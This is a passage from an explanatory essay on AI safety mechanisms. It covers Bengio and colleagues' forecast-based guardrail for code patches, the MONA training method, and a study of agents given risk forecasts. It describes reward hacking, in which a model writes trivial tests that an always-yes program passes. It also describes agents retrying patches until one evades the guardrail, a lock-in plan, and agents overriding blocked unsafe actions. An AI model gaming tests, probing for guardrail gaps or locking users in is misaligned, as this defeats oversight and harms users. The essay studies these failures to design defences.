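There may also be no consistent forecast. Suppose the maintainers will rework a patch if the forecast chance of breakage is above 0.2, and will otherwise ship it as it is. Reworking would lower the actual chance to 0.05, while the unchanged patch has a 0.3 chance of breakage. Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing the forecast that comes closest to being consistent. Here that is 0.2, which misses by 0.1, whereas any higher forecast would miss by more than 0.15. But 0.2 understates the risk and is too low to trigger the rework, so the maintainers would ship the patch unchanged. It would be better to forecast the chance of breakage if the patch ships as it is. That chance is 0.3 whatever anyone publishes, and the maintainers need it to decide whether to rework the patch.

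### The guardrail applied to a patch

In Lu and Bengio's security patch example, the system can deploy the patch or block it. Depending on the forecasts, it may also add safeguards, ask for a new plan, refer the decision to a person or fall back on a safe default.

Bengio and colleagues give an exact rule for releasing the predictor's own answers, which a developer can adapt to actions. For a harm H, it calculates

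Δ = logit P(H | do(deploy)) − logit P(H | do(wait)), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and counts a negative result as zero. The system withholds the patch if Δ is at least α. With α = 0.7, this happens when deploying the patch roughly doubles the odds of the harm. The table applies this threshold to some invented forecasts.

| Chance of harm if they wait | Chance if they deploy | Δ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
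| 2% | 5% | 0.95 | Withhold |
| 30% | 33% | 0.14 | Deploy |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.30 | Withhold |
| 20% | 5% | 0 | Deploy |

The first two patches both add three percentage points of risk, but the rule blocks only one of them. When risks are small, the change in log-odds depends roughly on the ratio of the new risk to the old one, so the rule allows a smaller absolute increase for rare harms than for common ones. The rule therefore suits catastrophes better than routine outages, for which a developer might prefer to limit the expected number of failures.

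The definition of H also matters. If it covers only outages, a security patch that raises their chance from 2 to 5 percent is withheld while attackers can still use the hole. If it also covers successful attacks, the same patch might lower the total chance of harm from 20 to 5 percent and be released. The rule assumes that withholding is the cautious option, which is often false for security patches. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need separate analysis. If H covers only outages and security holes, patch C also passes, because H leaves out lock-in.

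Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten releases each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.5 and the effects accumulate, a chance of one in 1,000 becomes about 13 percent, even though every release passed. The design therefore includes a second limit for the whole deployment, but does not specify how to divide it among individual actions.

Earlier proposals dealt with uncertainty about the forecast itself. Bengio (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, considered using the plausible theory that predicts the most harm. If three plausible theories predict that a patch has a 1, 2 and 30 percent risk of harm, the average is 11 percent, but this method would use 30 percent. That figure is a reliable upper limit only if one of the theories is right.

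A guardrail's predictor may also assign zero probability to the situation it is asked about, which leaves the conditional probability undefined. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier description of Scientist AI, suggests rejecting questions whose premise is too unlikely. This would stop some bizarre plans, but perhaps also some good new ideas.

### What carries the safety bound

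A predictor could defeat its own guardrail by repeatedly underestimating harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, deploying it raises the log-odds of H by more than the limit for the whole deployment. They sort predictors into bands according to how far the training objective places them from the exact posterior, and prove that at every step of training

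P(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

The proof is a few lines of algebra and relies mainly on Requirement 5.23, which assumes that C exists. For the bound to be useful, C must also be small. Consequence-invariant training supports this assumption, because no signal leads training toward predictors that cause H, but it doesn't prove that C is small. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident. For example, a network might learn the shortcut of treating rare harms as impossible. Another requirement, that training give noticeable weight to questions about harm, should make this less likely.

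The argument that R is tiny relies on the premise that danger requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 people, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If each error had an independent 1 percent chance, the chance of all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and do not assume independence in the theorem. But a neural network's errors are often far from independent. If a single false belief would cause all 10,000 errors and had a 1 percent chance of arising, the chance of all the errors would also be 1 percent.

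The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by missing data, which may be the most common problem for software. It compares the predictor with the best conclusions anyone could draw from the records, not with the truth. If a bank's private program relies on the wording of an error message and no record mentions it, even a perfectly honest predictor may not predict that changing the message could break the program. The theorem is only about predictors that would mislead people in a coordinated way.

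Nobody can directly calculate C or R for a real system, but researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would show that R or C is too large. A search that found none would be weaker evidence, since dangerous predictors might be rare or just hard to recognize.

### The agent behind the guardrail

The scaffold may call an untrusted model that plans and acts, so the whole system can be an agent even if its predictor isn't. A coding model that has learned to exploit tests could still write the patches. If the guardrail blocks one, the model can try another, and this retrying favors patches that the guardrail wrongly allows. If the predictor misses one dangerous patch in 100 and its misses are independent, a model that submits 100 different dangerous patches has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. Bengio and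 colleagues leave the safety of such scaffolds, and attacks through carefully worded questions, to future work.

These designs answer the objection that a good predictor must plan its own investigations. The scaffold can search, run programs and query databases for the predictor, but only to improve the answer to the current question. If a trained component chooses which tests to run, its training must reward better predictions, not effects in the world. Running the tests of 200 dependants would fit this rule. A canary release also affects people, so it would have to pass the guardrail like any other action.

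Lu and Bengio add controls that do not depend on the predictor, including limits on what the agent can access, independent checks, and monitoring that the agent cannot see or alter. Some harms can be prevented without a forecast. If the gym's booking service had checked who owned a reservation, the assistant could not have cancelled a stranger's place.

### MONA: approval instead of later results

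Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from an agent that acts and change how developers train it. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected to follow. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", uses only

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps do not strengthen earlier ones.

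In ordinary training, the plan to lock users in with patch C and charge them later could earn a large reward at the end, and training would strengthen every step that led to it. Under MONA, the reward for releasing C depends only on how the overseer judges that step at the time. An agent has a control incentive for a quantity if it could score higher by controlling it. The paper proves that an ordinary agent has this incentive for all later states and rewards, while an agent trained with MONA has it for none of them.

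Farquhar and colleagues tested this on test-driven development, in which a programmer writes the tests before the code. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote tests for a programming problem and earned a reward if they were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. It then wrote a solution and earned a reward based on those tests.

Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that all had the same correct answer. For a function that checks whether a number is prime, for instance, the tests could use only 2, 3, 5 and 7, and a program that always answers "yes" would pass. The measured reward rose, but the programs did badly on high-quality tests that the model never saw. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did much better on these hidden tests. Farquhar and colleagues found this reversal in the averages over ten training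 runs with each method.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for writing correct tests, whether they are easy or thorough. Its solution then earns 1 point with easy tests but an average of only 0.6 with thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours easy tests by 2 points to 1.6. MONA trains the choice of tests on the first reward alone, which is 1 point either way, so it favours neither. If an overseer adds 0.3 points for good coverage, thorough tests earn 1.3 points to easy tests' 1, and MONA favours thorough tests.

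The overseer must be able to recognize that varied tests will be more useful, but doesn't have to notice the cheating. Farquhar and colleagues found that better foresight improved the results and that even noisy foresight could work well. The approval can come from people, another model, a fixed formula or a lengthy research project, as long as it doesn't depend on the observed results of the agent's action. When the researchers let approval depend on those results, the agent could again learn to cheat over several steps.

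MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so writing a patch that recognizes the test inputs may take only one step. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. If the date library's maintainer is the overseer and likes the idea of captive users, she can approve patch C. MONA restricts an agent to plans that make sense to the overseer, and users might not accept those plans.

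MONA can make an agent less capable, because the agent won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. Agents now work for hours, and Cursor is adapting its training to reward complete results, so agents have more opportunity to learn the kind of cheating that MONA targets.

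### What agents do with forecasts

Both designs need someone to use a forecast well, and a study of current agents suggests that this is difficult. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* compares agents that had no separate forecasts, agents that could ask for one, and agents that had to submit their actions for a forecast and could be blocked based on the result. After a block, the agent proposed a different action. In the main experiments, the same language model acted and made the forecasts.

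The table gives scores out of 100 on digital office work. Safety means keeping to the limits on tools, files and information sharing.

| Model | Safety: none | Safety: advisory | Safety: binding | Completion: none | Completion: advisory | Completion: binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
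| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Binding forecasts improved safety for all four models, but used about 6.3 times as many tokens on average. Advisory forecasts made little difference. The agents asked for one in only 25 to 47 percent of tasks. When they did, they usually changed their next action, but rarely from unsafe to safe. Some used a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of what they had already decided to do.

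The pattern did not hold for simulated household tasks. Binding forecasts raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed with confirmed safety from 20 to 33 percent, but lowered it for the other three models. Small differences there may be noise, because GPT-5.6-Terra's share fell from 27.5 to 22 percent when forecasts were optional, even though it never asked for one. Qwen's drop from 76.8 to 73.4 on office work is more convincing, since its score also fell by about five points or more when each of two other models made the forecasts.

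The researchers then altered the forecasts in five ways. When they replaced the explanations given to Qwen with irrelevant text, its safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Four of the five alterations left the judgment that controlled the block intact, which weakens the evidence that forecasts don't matter. The fifth also reversed that judgment. Safety was then 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a high safety score is not evidence of good forecasting.

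For Scientist AI, these results favour a guardrail that can block actions over one that only advises. The forecasters were ordinary language models, so the results don't show whether Scientist AI's training would produce an honest predictor. The results also show that checking one action at a time is not enough. When the researchers ran each of Qwen's proposed actions in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened, the safety score was 84.7, no better than with forecasts, and the agent could still break rules later in the task.

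In one household task, the guardrail stopped an agent from pouring water beside a live power strip and recommended switching the strip off. The strip had no switch the agent could use, so the agent proposed pouring again. The forecaster then estimated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although it identified the strip as still live. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check. A guardrail for code patches would need to keep a record of why it blocked an earlier version and require evidence that the problem was gone.

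Risk forecasts also tended to get worse beyond the next action. Several models missed many more dangerous actions when forecasting further ahead, even though their overall accuracy stayed fairly high because most actions were harmless. This is also a problem for MONA, since its overseer must judge how useful an action will be much later. But the overseer works during training and can spend far longer on each judgment than a guardrail that has to answer before every action.

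A developer could use Scientist AI's predictor to supply the approval for MONA, since that approval would be a forecast rather than an observed result. Training would then favour any action that the predictor wrongly approved, so the agent could learn to act on the predictor's errors. If the same predictor also served as the guardrail, it would probably fail to catch those actions.
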